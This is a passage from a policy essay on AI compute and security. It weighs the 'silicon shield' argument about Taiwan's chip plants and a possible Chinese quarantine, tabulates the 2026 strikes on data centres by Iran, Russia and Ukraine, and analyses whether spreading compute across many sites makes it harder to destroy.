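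Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the usual account of the shield puts too much weight on TSMC. If the company could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, because it could capture the plants and run them. In their view, capture is pointless because TSMC needs ASML's machines, ASML needs German light sources and optics, and chip designers need software that is mostly American. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

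They say their research on trade and conflict supports the broader point. Trade still discourages military conflict, but the effect depends on whether countries trade things they can't replace, not on how much they trade. Russia redirected its energy exports after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas nobody can quickly replace an ASML machine.

Their argument is convincing about a state that wants to seize the plants, but less so about one that wants to stop them from operating, which doesn't care that they depend on foreign machines. The threat to cut China off also works only if China still has something to lose. Export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so the West can't threaten to withhold those. It could still withhold design software, older machines and the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington has cleared for sale to about ten Chinese companies.

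Pham and Scholten think broad export controls push China to build its own supply chain, which would leave it with less to lose from a war. They want narrower controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They favour a TSMC plant in Arizona, because it would still depend on allied suppliers, but they oppose trying to move the whole supply chain to the United States. They admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an attack soon might prefer to keep China's technology as far behind as possible.

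By this reasoning, more chip plants would not necessarily make war more likely if they all depended on the same few suppliers. But abundant compute would weaken deterrence if the United States and China each produced it with a complete chip industry of their own.

### Holding the chips hostage

China could also pressure Taiwan without damaging the chip plants. In a quarantine, its coastguard would stop and inspect ships bound for the island and call this law enforcement, whereas a blockade is openly military. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only a couple of weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas. The plants would soon depend on which tankers China let through, and China could demand concessions from Taiwan or the United States in exchange for letting fuel in.

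The silicon shield offers little protection against a quarantine of Taiwan, because the plants survive and China can ease the pressure whenever it likes. American dependence on Taiwan could even help China, since Washington would have to choose between making concessions and losing chips it can't replace. A quarantine starts as economic coercion, but it could turn into a war if the US Navy escorted tankers through it.

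Pham and Scholten reply that any disruption in Taiwan would spread through the chip industry and give many countries a reason to act against China. They think this could deter a quarantine if governments made clear in advance what would trigger retaliation. China would also suffer, because its electronics factories use many Taiwanese chips that the export controls don't cover. But China could start with a few inspections and gradually add more, which would make it hard for other governments to agree on when to respond.

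### The attacks of 2026

At least 27 attacks on data centres had taken place by 17 October 2026, according to a conservative estimate cited in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war. Such attacks date back to at least 2022, when Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets, according to Microsoft.

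The table lists the best-documented attacks of 2026. Its main sources are *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank; Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026); and Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

| Date | Attacker | Site | Immediate effect |
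|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iran | Three Amazon sites, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain | Banking, payment and other services failed |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Services continued from backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Site shut down |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site stopped working |
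| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Site shut down |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Bank disclosed little about the damage |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Company disclosed little about the damage |

**Iran and Amazon.** Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Drones hit the two in the Emirates directly. RUSI says that debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that an Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such sites support enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, though it isn't known whether the strikes affected any of it.

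RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the sites were being used for. It suggests Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. American technology companies made good targets for this because they matter so much to the American stock market.

The strikes cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. By mid-September, Amazon had permanently lost the customer data in one of its zones in the Emirates and in all its zones in Bahrain, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. It was still trying to recover data from two other zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

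**Russia and Ukraine.** Russia's defence ministry said that Ukrainian data centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. The next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". A strike on 25 September killed several people and disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*.

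Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, retaliation for these attacks. Benson (2026) points out in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that the strikes also fitted a wider campaign against the Russian economy. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strike on Sberbank's site as part of a series apparently aimed at Russian AI, which suggests another motive.

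After the first strike, Yandex moved work to its other sites. It had practised losing one of its six data centres, but within four days Ukraine had hit three, and the company ran out of spare capacity. Russians couldn't order taxis, make payments or check their email. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years, according to the Fortune article.

Services came back sooner than that. By 29 October Yandex said the main functions of all its services were working, as Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported. In November it said it had recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data and that the rest was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By its own figures, it had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on its storage service by early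 December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

The hardware will probably take longer to replace. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who expected deliveries to take up to six months. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily buy because of sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations still expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind.

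### What the attacks show

Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war before these attacks, for reasons unrelated to data centres. The attacks show what states will bomb during a war, but not why they start one. In Meierding's study of oil, too, most of the fighting in places with oil was over other issues.

The attacks show that American ownership doesn't make a site safe from a country that the United States is already bombing. Russia's nuclear weapons also didn't protect data centres on its own territory. But the attacks don't show that data centres fail to deter war. To test that, we would need to know whether states at peace hold back from attacking countries with valuable sites.

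The fighting did spread to data centres. Russia attacked Ukraine's sites in September, and Ukraine responded in October with strikes on larger ones. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, also expects attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war. There is little evidence of this yet. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia for an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October, but the arsonists were probably targeting equipment for the satellite internet service Starlink.

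A data centre is more likely to be attacked if soldiers and civilians share it. Under the laws of war, an army may strike a site with both uses if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can't reliably tell from outside whether its enemy is using a commercial site. The attacker can therefore claim a military reason for hitting almost any commercial data centre.

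Iran has continued to threaten data centres. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. In October its security chief warned that Iran would attack data centres and undersea cables if fighting resumed. The Emirates had promised to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, so hosting the campus also meant siding with the United States.

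In September, Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising their plan for a single ten-square-mile AI data centre campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of Reuters' sources now expected a network of sites across the country instead. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The first gigawatt of capacity will probably go ahead at the original site, with extra protection.

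### One large site or many small ones

Dispersing compute makes it harder to destroy nearly all of it at once. If an attacker strikes every site a country has, with an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 80 per cent when there is one site and about 11 per cent when there are ten.

| Number of equal sites | Chance of destroying at least 90% of capacity | Average loss |
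|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 38% | 80% |
| 30 | 12% | 80% |

The average loss doesn't change, so whether dispersal deters an attack depends on what the attacker wants. A government trying to stop a rival's most dangerous AI project, as in mutual assured AI malfunction, needs to destroy nearly everything and would find 30 sites much less tempting than one. A government that wants to cause outages and expense, as Iran and Ukraine apparently did, can achieve that by hitting a few of them. (If one weakness, such as a gap in air defence, exposed all the sites together, dispersal would help less than the table suggests.)

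The attacker also needs more drones to strike more sites, but this may not cost much. If it takes 20 drones at $50,000 each to destroy a site, attacking ten sites costs $10 million instead of $1 million, which is still very little compared with the $38 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of data centres. Dispersal protects better against a rival that has few weapons able to reach the sites, or that relies on sabotage and has to get people into each one.

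Defending many sites is expensive. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, less than 3 per cent of the price of a one-gigawatt campus. If that campus were split into ten smaller sites too far apart to share a battery, protecting them all would cost about 26 per cent of what they cost to build. Cheaper defences can't stop ballistic missiles. Even a government with enough money may not find enough Patriots, because the war with Iran has used up so many interceptors.

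The owners of smaller sites could leave them undefended and rely on spare capacity instead. If the sites have equal capacity, the share of total capacity that must sit idle equals the share of sites the owner could lose while keeping full service. Yandex could have survived the loss of one of its six sites with 17 per cent of its capacity idle, but surviving the loss of three would have required 50 per cent. With 30 sites, it could have lost three with only 10 per cent idle. Abundance makes such reserves more affordable, but while chips remain scarce, a company gives up a lot of revenue by leaving them unused.

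An AI company can answer customers' questions from almost any data centre and easily copy its data and trained models to other sites. But training the most advanced models works best on many closely connected chips, which is one reason companies build enormous sites. Data centre construction therefore tends to produce a few very large targets as well as many small ones.

Ukraine protected some of its most important data by storing it in allied European countries. To destroy those servers, Russia would have to attack countries it is not at war with, most of them members of NATO. But a government that hosts another country's data has to accept that its own data centres may become targets in that country's war. Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country, which left it more exposed to Ukraine's strikes.
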